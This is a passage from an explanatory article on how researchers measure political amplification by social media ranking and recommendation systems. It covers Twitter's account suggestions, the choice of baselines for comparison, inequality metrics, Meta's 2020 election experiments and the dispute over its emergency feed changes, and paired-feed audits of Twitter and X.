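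Twitter's "Who to Follow" feature, introduced in July 2010, uses software to choose which accounts to recommend. It mostly suggests accounts followed by the people a user already follows. In *WTF*, a description of the system, Twitter engineers Gupta, Goel and colleagues credited it with millions of new connections a day. *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) compared the four weeks before the feature's launch with the four weeks after. New follows rose by 22%, from 7.7 million a day to 9.5 million. Accounts with at least 100,000 followers gained followers about 50% faster than before, while accounts with fewer than 10,000 gained them about 15% faster.

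Popular accounts benefited more partly because the software suggested them more often, and partly because users were more likely to accept a suggestion when they recognised the name. The study was a before-and-after comparison without a control group, but the jump was sudden and Twitter released no other major product at the time. The researchers did not look at parties, but a party with several very popular politicians would probably have gained more from the feature than a party with many obscure ones, even though politics played no part in the software's suggestions.

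Turning off contact suggestions does not restore a network to its earlier state. In *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that the effects persisted in a simulated network after the suggestions stopped, because people went on to meet new contacts through those the software had suggested. Ranked feeds can have a similar lasting effect. In the 2023 experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues found that users whom the algorithmic feed had led to follow conservative activists kept following them after switching it off.

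Twitter's own experiment avoided part of the problem because its control users had not had a ranked home feed since 2016, so their own feeds could not have steered them towards the accounts that ranking favoured. If ranking led users with ranked feeds to follow more Conservative politicians, the experiment rightly counted the extra views as an effect of ranking. But control users still received account suggestions and search results, and any bias in those remained in the baseline. The criticism applies more strongly to audits that compare the same user's ranked and chronological feeds, because years of ranking may have shaped the list of followed accounts that both feeds draw on.

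The chronological feed is also biased towards accounts that post often. Milli and colleagues found that news outlets were much more dominant in chronological feeds than in ranked ones, probably because outlets post more than ordinary people do. If two parties have the same followers, one that posts twice as often as the other gets twice as much of the chronological feed. Ranking that reduced this advantage would appear to suppress the busier party.

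### Other baselines

Stray and colleagues agree that no baseline is neutral, because nobody can say how many people ought to see a given post. They suggest comparing more than two algorithms where possible, and propose measuring "relative algorithmic amplification", the change in a post's distribution when one algorithm replaces another and user behavior stays the same.

This definition makes a claim of amplification precise, but it does not solve Lum and Lazovich's problem. Holding behaviour constant means keeping the lists of followed accounts as they are, so parties A and B would both still score 0%. The definition is also hard to apply because people respond to a new algorithm. When Facebook reduced the visibility of sensational posts about health and politics, some publishers switched to sensational posts about crime. Stray and colleagues suggest experiments run by the platform, participants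 who click according to fixed rules, and trials in one country at a time, but they concede that researchers may be able to measure only the short-term effect.

One of the other baselines they mention is a feed of randomly selected posts. It does not depend on whom anyone follows, but it favours whoever posts most, and on a global platform it would fill with posts in languages the user can't read. Hardly anyone would want such a feed, so comparing against it is of little use for judging any choice a platform might really make. Another option is the previous version of the ranking system, which is useful for judging an update, but the comparison can't detect any favouritism that both versions share.

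TikTok relies much less on followed accounts, so auditors there need a different baseline. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), researchers gave test accounts interests such as gaming or food and used each account's early feed as its baseline. They measured the share of matching videos before the feed began to adapt and how far that share rose afterward. This shows how strongly TikTok responds to a user's interests. It would miss a preference that TikTok applied to everyone from the first video, such as showing all new users more of one party.

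To audit account suggestions, an auditor could compare today's network with the one that existed before the suggestions began, or with the one that would have developed without them. These comparisons can give opposite answers. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which suggesting friends of friends made a network less segregated than it was at the start, but more segregated than it would have been if people had formed links at random. The second comparison requires a model of how the network would have developed, so its result depends on the model's assumptions.

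### Measuring exposure without a baseline

Lum and Lazovich prefer audits that don't use a baseline. They suggest counting how many people see harmful material, since any exposure to it is unwelcome. To find unfair treatment of groups, auditors could test each part of the system for bias, although parts that are fair on their own may produce an unfair result together. Auditors could also compare the groups' exposure directly and separately check how satisfied readers are, so that a platform can't equalize exposure by showing people posts they dislike.

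Comparing how many views each group gets, without a baseline, works better for some groups than for others. Few people think a party with 5% of the vote should get as many views as one with 40%, but using votes, followers or opinion polls to set a fair share means choosing a baseline again. *Lecture II* (2024), a lecture on how platforms distribute attention, proposes a scale from zero to one for how widely a system distributes a post, whether to everyone, only to followers, or only to people who visit the author's profile. This also avoids choosing a baseline, but a popular politician will score higher than an unpopular one even if the system treats them alike.

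Economists' measures of income inequality don't require group labels. The Gini coefficient, for example, is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has nearly everything. In *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*, Lazovich, Belli and colleagues (2022) applied such measures to more than 100 million accounts that posted on Twitter in August 2021. The Gini coefficient for views was above 0.95, and the top 1% of accounts received more than 70% of views. Views of out-of-network posts were more unequally distributed than views of in-network posts, especially among accounts with few followers.

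Researchers again need a comparison to find out how much ranking adds to inequality. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* compared the posts published by accounts its participants followed with the posts Twitter showed the participants. The Gini coefficient was 0.72 for posts published and 0.83 for posts shown, so ranking concentrated attention further. This comparison also takes the participants' choice of accounts to follow as given.

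A more serious weakness for political audits is that inequality between individuals reveals little about inequality between parties. Suppose three left-wing politicians get 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 views, and three right-wing ones get 40,000, 50,000 and 50,000. The Gini coefficient is 0.25, and the right's average is more than twice the left's. If the left-wing politician with 10,000 views swaps audiences with a right-wing one with 50,000, both parties average about 33,000, but the Gini coefficient stays at 0.25. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a toy example, then tests it on 269 million posts by about 175,000 Twitter users matched to US voter records.

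Ghosh and colleagues measured likes and reposts because they had no data on views. On days when engagement was more unequal overall, the average gaps between age groups, races and genders also tended to be larger, but there was no significant link with gaps between political groups. They think this may be good news, because a platform could reduce inequality without much effect on the balance between parties. It also means that an auditor can't use the Gini coefficient as a substitute for comparing the parties. Lazovich and colleagues had warned that inequality measures can never fully replace comparisons between groups.

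### The case for keeping the chronological baseline

A chronological feed can be a useful baseline even though it isn't neutral. Platforms can build one, and several have let users choose one, so auditors can ask how a party's exposure would change if people switched to it while following the same accounts. That question has a definite answer, which matters to users choosing a feed and to legislators. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2021, the Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, would have made platforms liable in some cases for what their algorithms promoted but exempted feeds in chronological order. Anyone considering such a rule needs to know who would gain or lose exposure from the switch, however users came to follow the accounts they do.

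Lum and Lazovich call Twitter's study the best example so far of measuring amplification on a real platform, but they object to reading 0% amplification as proof that the platform has treated two parties equally. The worked example is enough to show that they are right.

It is still debatable how much of a list of followed accounts reflects the user's own choices. Someone who accepted a suggestion to follow a senator in 2015 could have unfollowed the senator since, so keeping the account is in some sense a choice. But people can't choose to follow politicians the platform never showed them, and the list doesn't record who those politicians were.

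On X, the chronological feed has also become less practical as a baseline. Social Media Today reported that the company had turned on Grok's ranking of the "Following" tab for everyone with the latest version of the app. The app also opened on "For You" even if the user had last closed it on "Following". People are likely to use a chronological feed less if they have to look for it, and an auditor who opens "Following" without switching it to chronological order is comparing two ranked feeds.

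## Meta's joint studies of the 2020 US election and the dispute over them

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, agreed to let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram with its own researchers. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. They reported that ranking strongly affected what people saw, but that changing it for three months had no measurable effect on their political attitudes. Unlike Twitter's study, the papers did not calculate amplification for each party, so they are better evidence about the mix of content in people's feeds and about people's opinions than about whether Facebook favoured one side.

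### Who controlled the research

Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team and picked 15 more academics to join it. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the academics proposed the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. The lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block a paper because of its results. The team registered its hypotheses and analysis plans in advance, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome finding. Meta paid for the project, but the academics took no money from the company.

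Meta kept the raw data. The academics could check the code, and sometimes watched over a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it, but they could not explore individual users' records on their own computers. They received platform-wide data only in aggregate.

Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project for three years, including about 350 online meetings. In a commentary in *Science*, he called the studies rigorous and trustworthy but argued that the project should not be a model for others because the academics had only "independence by permission". He explained the phrase to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

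Some of the academics wanted to design new versions of the feed and test whether they reduced polarization. Meta refused, so the experiments could remove or weaken existing features but could not test a better ranking system. Meta also refused when the lead researchers on one paper asked for network data, which shows who is connected to whom. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said they could have used network data, since another team in the project was already doing so. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more.

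Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects, and recommended finishing those papers before the others. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner points out that this could be read as an attempt to make the absence of large effects the main news. The order also has an innocent explanation, because experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to place in a leading journal. The academics agreed to it.

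Wagner's criticism is about the questions Meta ruled out and the data it withheld, which careful work on the permitted questions cannot make up for. Nothing he describes suggests that the published numbers are wrong.

The academics had no control over Meta's publicity. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, presented the experiments as further evidence that key features of Meta's platforms do not "alone" cause harmful affective polarization. Wagner told Hendrix that no serious researcher had claimed that social media was the sole cause, and that parts of Clegg's statement went beyond what the papers showed. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers came out, but held it back when Stroud and Tucker objected.

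### Three months on a chronological feed

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, randomly assigned consenting users to keep their algorithmic feed or receive a chronological one from 24 September to 23 December 2020. They recruited participants, including about 23,000 on Facebook, through invitations at the top of people's feeds, and ran the same test on Instagram. The control group kept the algorithmic feed, whereas Twitter's control group had the chronological one.

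Facebook's chronological feed contained more political posts and many more posts from untrustworthy sources, but far fewer uncivil posts. The last column of the table shows the average shares after applying the reported changes.

| Content on Facebook | Average share of the feed | Change on the chronological feed | Resulting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | about 15.6% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | about 4.4% |
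| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | about 1.8% |

Instagram changed less. Political content rose by 4.8% and untrustworthy content by 22.1%, from lower starting points, and uncivil content did not fall.

These figures are shares of what people saw, and people on the chronological feed saw less. Each day, the algorithmic group spent 73% more time on the platform than the average US monthly user, while the chronological group spent only 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about 21% less time than the algorithmic group (1.37/1.73 ≈ 0.79). (*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) mistakenly gives this drop as 73%, which is the difference between the algorithmic group and the average user.) If the number of posts seen fell in line with time spent, people on the chronological Facebook feed saw about 9% fewer political posts, even though politics made up a larger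 share of their feed. They would still have seen about a third more posts from untrustworthy sources.

The figures closest to an amplification audit are the shares of the feed that came from different political sources. The researchers called a source like-minded if it shared the user's estimated political leaning and cross-cutting if it had the opposite one. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of the algorithmic feed and 48.1% of the chronological one, while cross-cutting sources supplied 20.7% and 18.7%, respectively. Moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences therefore made up a smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one.

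Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed increased the share of like-minded sources by about 12% and that of cross-cutting sources by about 11%. Ranking seems to have favoured sources with a clear political leaning over moderate ones, with hardly any extra preference for the user's own side. AlgorithmWatch's *Social media algorithms are harmless, or are they?* concludes that the algorithm favours the user's own side because like-minded sources gained 5.6 percentage points and cross-cutting sources only 2.0, but like-minded sources started from a much larger share. The figures pool liberal and conservative users, so they cannot show whether ranking benefited either party.

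The surveys found no significant effect on affective polarization, on polarization over issues, on political knowledge or on participation in politics.

### Reshares, like-minded sources and what the null results rule out

One of two other Facebook experiments run during the same months removed all reshared posts from people's feeds. This cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Participants knew less about the news as a result, because reshares had also included a lot of reliable reporting. Their polarization did not change measurably.

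The other experiment ranked content from like-minded friends, Pages and groups lower. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that like-minded sources' share of what participants saw fell from 53.7% to 36.2% among the 23,377 participants. Sources that were neither like-minded nor cross-cutting made up most of the difference, gaining 10 percentage points, while cross-cutting sources gained 7. Participants also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they did see. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more in either direction.

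These results are precise, but they cover only reductions in like-minded content. For ethical reasons, the researchers chose not to increase it, and they acknowledge that an increase might raise polarization more than a decrease would lower it.

The timing also made change unlikely. Wagner thought an election campaign was probably the worst time to look for a fall in polarization, and would ideally have started almost two years earlier. People had also used Facebook for years before the experiment, and Tucker told the Washington Post, in remarks quoted by Reason, that the finding couldn't show what the world would be like without the past 10 to 15 years of social media. Past ranking may, for example, have lasting effects on whom people follow, a possibility the 2023 experiment on X later tested.

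A deeper limitation, as with Twitter's experiment, is that nearly everyone else kept a ranked feed. As Milli and colleagues point out, Guess and colleagues therefore could not detect any effect that ranking has by changing what people post. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more generally that randomized trials suit outcomes that each person experiences separately, but are poor at establishing the causes of social outcomes such as polarization. The null results still show that giving one person a different feed for three months during a campaign does little to that person's attitudes, but they don't show what would happen if the whole country's feeds changed.

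Later papers from the project fit the same pattern. In an experiment published in 2024, researchers led by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Hunt Allcott paid some users to deactivate their Facebook or Instagram accounts for the six weeks before the election. Affective polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations on each platform, which was not statistically significant after the team adjusted for testing many outcomes. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports an experiment in which researchers removed political ads from people's feeds. They detected no effect on knowledge or polarization, but the study lacked the statistical power to rule out effects on turnout and vote choice.

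Munger (2025), in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, argues that the project's statistical rules favoured Meta. The deactivation experiment estimated an effect of −0.026 on voting for Donald Trump, which Munger considers large enough to matter in a close election, but the result missed the threshold the team had set in advance. Strict thresholds protect against false positives, but when an experiment is expensive and nobody can repeat it, they also make it easy to mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Munger also objects that platforms change too fast for anyone to replicate the findings, so precise estimates from 2020 may be of little use for understanding Facebook today.

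### How far conservative and liberal audiences were apart

The experiments followed volunteers, but a team led by Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer used aggregated data on 208 million American adults whose politics Facebook could estimate. The team studied 640,000 links to political news, each shared more than 100 times between 1 September 2020 and 1 February 2021. Posts with such links made up only 3.9% of what US adults saw on Facebook.

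For each link, the team compared three audiences. The potential audience was everyone who could have seen the link in their feed, the exposed audience was everyone who saw it, and the engaged audience was everyone who clicked on, reacted to, commented on or reshared it. Any effect of ranking should appear as a difference between the potential and exposed audiences, although how often people open the app and how far they scroll also affect which posts they see.

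The team used a segregation index to measure how far apart conservative and liberal audiences were. Suppose outlet A has 80 conservative readers and 20 liberal ones, and outlet B has the reverse. The average conservative reads an outlet whose audience is 68% conservative (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%), while for the average liberal the share is 32%. The index is the difference, 0.36. It would be 0 if both sides read the same things in the same proportions, and 1 if they shared nothing. For exposed audiences on Facebook, the index for whole websites was around 0.35, close to this example.

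The researchers concluded that ideological segregation was higher among users who saw political news than among those who could have seen it, and higher still among those who engaged with it. News from Pages and Groups had more one-sided audiences than news from friends. Far more links had an almost exclusively conservative audience than an almost exclusively liberal one. Of the widely shared political links that Meta's fact-checkers rated false, 97% had more conservative than liberal viewers, though links rated false were a very small part of the total.

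Solomon Messing, a political scientist who had worked at Facebook and co-written its 2015 study of the same question, disputed that ranking had added to the segregation. In a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), he argued that the increase appears only when researchers group links by website. A website can carry both conservative and liberal material. If a site has two stories, one read by 90 conservatives and 10 liberals and the other by 10 conservatives and 90 liberals, its combined audience is evenly split and its segregation index is 0, but the index is 0.64 when the stories are counted separately. Links to YouTube and Twitter have this problem. When the team counted individual links, overall segregation was about the same before and after ranking.

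González-Bailón and Lazer replied that this average hides opposite effects, since ranking increased segregation for links that users and Pages posted but greatly reduced it for links in Groups. They added that the cluster of links with an almost entirely conservative audience grew after ranking, even when they counted links individually. They also cited the chronological-feed experiment, saying that the algorithm increased like-minded posts more than it decreased cross-cutting ones. This misstates the experiment, in which the algorithmic feed contained more of both.

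Messing has the better case on the overall figure, because grouping by website discards information the team had, and the team warned in its own paper that this understates segregation. González-Bailón and Lazer are right that an average of zero does not mean ranking did nothing. They found that people had joined one-sided Groups and that ranking, contrary to the usual suspicion, then showed them a more mixed selection of what those Groups posted.

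In his longer analysis, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Messing noted that the same paper's supplementary figures seemed to show ranking giving both conservatives and liberals more liberal content than their potential feeds contained. He suspected that conservative links more often broke Facebook's rules, or came close enough for the company to reduce their visibility. This would be a tilt to the left on Facebook at about the time Twitter was measuring a tilt to the right on its own platform. The evidence is weaker than Twitter's because there was no random assignment and the comparison includes Facebook's action against misinformation as well as its ordinary ranking.

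### The 63 emergency changes

Around the election, Meta temporarily changed Facebook's feed to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. It called these changes "break-glass" measures. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) counted 63 such changes during the chronological-feed experiment, none of which Guess and colleagues had reported. The changes affected the algorithmic feed, with which the experiment compared the chronological feed.

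This matters most for the finding on untrustworthy sources. Their share of content was 68.8% higher in the chronological feed than in the algorithmic one. Bagchi and colleagues suspected that much of this difference came from the emergency measures. If so, the finding doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation, as a reader could easily conclude.

They tested this with a separate Meta dataset on views of news links across Facebook. The share of views going to untrustworthy news fell by around 24% from election day, 3 November 2020, and stayed lower until 8 March 2021. The critics therefore concluded that the temporary changes may explain a considerable part of the reported difference.

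By a rough calculation from the critics' figures, correcting for the measures shrinks the finding by between a quarter and a half but does not reverse it. Untrustworthy sources made up about 2.6% of the algorithmic feed and 4.4% of the chronological one, or 41% less in the algorithmic feed. If the measures cut the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 3.4% without them, which is 22% below the chronological figure. If they applied only from 3 November, they covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and the corrected figure is about 32% below.

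Even this range depends on assumptions. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to outlets with poor ratings for factual reporting, while Guess and colleagues counted all posts from sources with at least two reports of misinformation. The drop might also have causes other than the algorithm, since the news changed after the election. The measures may have reduced untrustworthy posts on the chronological feed too, because friends who saw fewer of them had fewer to reshare. In that case the correction would be smaller.

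The exact dates of most of the changes are not public. A later paper from Meta's partnership, on how posts spread during the election, suggests that some took effect before 3 November. As Iyer describes it, views of widely reshared misinformation dropped to almost nothing in the two weeks before election day, about when Meta was introducing the measures. This supports the critics' premise that Facebook's software was behaving unusually. The most direct check would be to compare the two groups of participants in late September and early October, before any of the changes began.

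In their original paper, Guess and colleagues had said that their results might have been different if Facebook had used another ranking system. This is a fair defence of the experiment, because random assignment means the paper correctly describes what happened when people left the algorithm that Facebook was running that autumn. But readers could not tell from this general caveat that the algorithm had changed during the experiment, in a way designed to affect one of the outcomes.

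*Science* published the criticism in September 2024 with an editorial, Thorp and Vinson's *Context matters in social media* (2024). According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which quotes the Wall Street Journal, the editors wanted the caveat to be more prominent than an ordinary comment below the paper. They accepted that the measures might have affected the paper's conclusions.

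The critics also overreached. University College Dublin, where one of them works, said the omission had helped create the impression that Facebook's and Instagram's feeds were largely reliable sources of trustworthy news. Guess and colleagues had compared two feeds and found less untrustworthy content in one, but they had not called that feed reliable.

The null results on attitudes are harder to correct than the exposure figures. The experiment compared the chronological feed with an algorithmic feed that the emergency measures may have made calmer than usual. The usual algorithm might have had a larger effect on polarization, but Bagchi and colleagues have no data on attitudes, so they cannot show that it would have.

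The same doubt applies to the segregation study, although the critics did not examine it. Its data run from September 2020 to February 2021, so about three of its five months fall after election day. Conservatives made up most of the audience for links that fact-checkers rated false, so any rule that pushes down untrustworthy news will reduce the reach of conservative outlets more, even if it treats every outlet alike. The tilt towards liberal content that Messing noticed may partly reflect the months after the election.

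### The 2018 ranking change in leaked documents

Meta had also studied the political effects of its ranking without outside academics. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the Wall Street Journal and US authorities. Some of them are about a ranking change that Facebook announced in January 2018 to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions". It gave much more weight to comments and reshares than to likes. Facebook presented the change as a way to bring friends and family closer together.

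The change also gave publishers and politicians a reason to write posts that people would argue about. In the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) quoted internal memos in which Facebook's researchers warned of unhealthy effects on political and news content. European parties had complained to the company that they now had to attack their opponents more to be seen. One Polish party's social media team estimated that negative posts had risen from half to 80% of its total, and blamed the new algorithm.

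The 2020 experiments could not detect this kind of effect, because the volunteers in both groups saw posts that politicians had already adapted to the ranked feed.

The leaked accounts are far weaker evidence in other respects. The Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party that has become more negative has reason to blame the platform. The documents compare the periods before and after the change without a control group, while European politics was changing for other reasons. They also describe pressure on parties of different leanings to become more negative, but do not establish that the change gave the left or the right more reach.

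Outside data offer a partial check. In *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024) tracked Americans' views, clicks and reactions for 1,231 news sites from January 2017 to December 2020, using the same kind of data as Bagchi and colleagues. In a September 2025 revision, they identify two points when the news that conservatives and liberals engaged with diverged further and fell in average quality, and they link each to a major update of Facebook's feed. Engagement rose at one of these points and fell at the other.

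The timing is consistent with an effect of ranking, and the four years of data cover more than a single unusual autumn. But the researchers worked from monthly totals, and other things also changed in those months. The data show what people saw and did after Facebook had ranked the posts, not what they would have seen under a different ranking, so researchers cannot use them to separate a change in the software from a change in its users.

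Some Meta employees said in internal documents that the company withdrew the emergency measures after the election for the sake of growth, according to Horwitz's 2023 book *Broken Code*, which Bagchi and colleagues cite. Outsiders have no experiment that could test this claim about motive. If the employees are right, Meta chose not to keep the algorithm that made Facebook look best at limiting misinformation.

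## Comparing the two feeds of the same real user

Paired-feed comparisons usually rely on volunteers who install a browser extension that copies the posts on their screen. Such audits of Twitter and X have found that ranking favours angrier and more partisan posts. Their results differ on whether ranking shows people more posts from their own side or from their opponents.

### What pairing gains and what it leaves out

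Suppose politics takes up 60% of one volunteer's algorithmic feed and 50% of their chronological feed, while the figures for a second volunteer, a football fan, are 12% and 2%. Ranking adds ten percentage points for each. An auditor who recorded only the first volunteer's algorithmic feed and the fan's chronological feed would find a difference of 58 points, 48 of them due to the volunteers' different interests. Comparing each person's two feeds cancels out anything that affects both equally, including the person's age, their party and the day's news.

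Random assignment evens out such differences only on average, so a randomized experiment needs more people to be equally precise. The variance of the estimated effect is 2σ²/n when each feed has its own n users, and 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n when n users each supply both feeds. Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome among users, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes in a user's two feeds. If ρ is 0.8, 800 volunteers with paired feeds give as precise an estimate as a randomized experiment with 8,000 users, half on each feed.

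But each volunteer still uses only one of the feeds. The recordings show what the other would have contained that day. They can't show whether someone would open the app less often or change their mind after months of using that other feed, which is why the 2023 experiment on X assigned people to feeds as well as recording what the feeds contained. Comparing the recordings also misses much of the effect of past ranking on whom the volunteers follow, since those follows shape both feeds.

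Paired audits include only a few hundred people, so they measure each political side's share of the posts in the volunteers' feeds rather than a party's reach across the platform. The results therefore depend on who volunteers.

### French users and the accounts they follow

For *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, Paul Bouchaud, David Chavalarias and Maziyar Panahi analysed the feeds of 463 people who used Twitter on a computer in March and early April 2023. The participants heard about the project through French newspapers, radio and Twitter advertisements. In return for taking part, they received a report on the political diversity of their own feeds.

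The researchers compared the in-network posts that appeared on each participant's screen over two weeks with all the posts that the followed accounts had published. This was a looser pairing, because they did not record a chronological feed. Suppose the accounts a user follows publish 1,000 posts, 200 of them from left-wing accounts, and 24 of the 100 in-network posts that reach the screen come from those left-wing accounts. Their share has risen from 20% to 24%, so their amplification is +20%. Shares have to add up to 100%, so one group can gain only if another loses. In Twitter's own study every party could gain at once, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

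Bouchaud and colleagues used data on who reposted whom during the 2022 French elections to score each account by its closeness to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left, Emmanuel Macron in the centre and Marine Le Pen on the far right. The table gives the results for in-network posts, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Participants | Accounts on their own side | Accounts further left | Accounts further right |
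|---|---|---|---|
| Far left (51 people) | +21.8% (5.0 to 42.6) | – | −11.2% (−32.8 to 12.4) |
| Left and centre-left (92) | +21.1% (10.6 to 32.6) | −10.2% (−27.7 to 7.4) | −31.4% (−45.7 to −19.9) |
| Centre-right (33) | −23.8% (−43.9 to −2.6) | +44.1% (−28.1 to 145.6) | +88.0% (31.3 to 168.0) |

Left-wing participants saw more of the accounts that shared their politics. Among centre-right participants the pattern reversed, and accounts to their right gained most. This reversal is based on 33 people, and the intervals are very wide. The audit had too few far-right participants to show whether ranking favoured their own side, as it did for the far left.

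Politics may not be the direct cause of these differences. Twitter's software grouped users into communities according to whom they followed. The researchers grouped users in a similar way and found that accounts from a participant's own community, about 4% of those the participant followed, appeared twice as often as their output would predict. People in the same community tend to share political views, so favouring a user's community would look like favouring the user's political side. The feed also favoured quiet accounts. Accounts that posted fewer than 1.4 times a week gained 162%, while those that posted more than ten times a day lost 22%. The centre-right accounts may simply have posted more than others.

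About 37% of the posts in the participants' feeds were out-of-network, and the results for these posts look quite different. For far-left participants, far-right posts were 4.2 times as common among out-of-network posts as among posts from followed accounts. The ratio was 3.7 for left and centre-left participants and 1.9 for centre-right participants. The first two ratios start from a low base because left-wing people follow few far-right accounts. Even so, the same feed could show a left-wing user more of their own side from accounts they followed and more of the far right from accounts they didn't.

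### American users judge the posts

Between 11 and 27 February 2023, Milli and colleagues recorded both feeds of each volunteer. Their extension copied and hid the first ten posts of the algorithmic feed while the researchers requested the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. The volunteers then answered questions about all the posts in random order. The 806 users could take part up to four times and supplied 1,730 pairs of feeds. On average, only 2.35 of the ten posts appeared in both feeds.

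Posts in the algorithmic feed were more partisan than those in the chronological feed and more often hostile to the political side opposite their author's, both by 0.24 SD. They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD across all posts and 0.75 SD among political ones. According to the study's supplement, 52% of political posts in the chronological feed expressed some anger, compared with 62% in the algorithmic feed. Posts hostile to the other side made up about 8.5% of all posts in the chronological feed and 11.6% in the algorithmic one.

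After reading posts from the algorithmic feed, users also felt worse about the other side (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08 SD). Meta's experiments found no effect on affective polarization, but the two results are compatible. Milli and colleagues asked readers how they reacted to a single post they had just seen, and that reaction may fade within minutes.

Users were also asked whether they wanted to see posts like each one. Across all posts, they liked the algorithm's selection very slightly more (0.06 SD), but they liked its political posts less (−0.18 SD). They rejected 22% of those, compared with 16% of the political posts in the chronological feed. Although Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the ranked feed, these lower ratings are evidence against the defence that ranking merely gives people what they want. The gap is modest, though,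 as users still said they wanted 56% of the political posts that the algorithm chose, against 60% in the chronological feed.

To see what a feed based on these stated wishes would look like, the researchers re-sorted each user's roughly 20 posts by the user's answers and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. This suggests that people's considered preferences are also partisan, but the exercise can't show what a platform could do with all its available posts, because it drew on only about 20 per user, half of them picked for engagement.

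### More from opponents, mostly for the left

In the earlier version of the paper, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published, Milli and colleagues reported that ranking raised the reader's own side from 48% to 50% of political posts and the opposing side from 11% to 16%. They said they found no evidence of a "filter bubble", a feed that shuts out opposing views. The supplement splits these averages by the reader's politics and shows two different patterns.

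| Political posts from | Left-leaning users, chronological | Left-leaning users, algorithmic | Right-leaning users, chronological | Right-leaning users, algorithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own side | 49% | 50% | 42% | 44% |
| Moderates | 43% | 34% | 37% | 35% |
| The opposing side | 8% | 16% | 21% | 21% |

For left-leaning users, ranking replaced some moderate posts with posts from the right, whose share nearly doubled. For right-leaning users, the total share of posts from the left did not change, but posts that these users considered far left rose from 4% to 8% of the feed, while milder left-wing posts fell from 17% to 13%.

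Across all participants, right-leaning posts rose from 16% to 23% of political posts, while left-leaning ones stayed at 43%. But 77% of participants leaned left, which exaggerates the increase. By a rough calculation, if participants had been split evenly between left and right, right-leaning posts would have risen from 25% to 30% and left-leaning ones from 35% to 36%. The right would still have gained more, as it did in most countries in Twitter's 2020 experiment.

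One account complicates that reading. Elon Musk's posts appeared 151 times in the chronological feeds and 1,387 times in the algorithmic ones, or roughly one post in twelve. No other account gained more than 144 appearances. During the study, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had deployed code to boost Musk's posts, which Musk denied. If readers judged many of those posts to be political and right-leaning, then one man's account produced a good part of the right's gain in February 2023. That would still be amplification of right-leaning content, but it would reveal little about how the software treated an ordinary Republican politician. (*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) later reanalysed these recordings to find out which kinds of account gain visibility.)

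### Posts that conflict with the reader's values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked at values instead of party labels. They recorded the "For You" and "Following" feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. They used quotas to match the country's mix of ethnicity, gender and party, which avoids the left-leaning pool of the earlier studies. Participants rated how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, security, caring for others and protecting nature. A language model labelled the values each post expressed.

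The analysis covered only posts from followed accounts. For each value, the researchers estimated whether expressing it made a post more or less likely to appear in "For You". The ranking promoted posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and nature.

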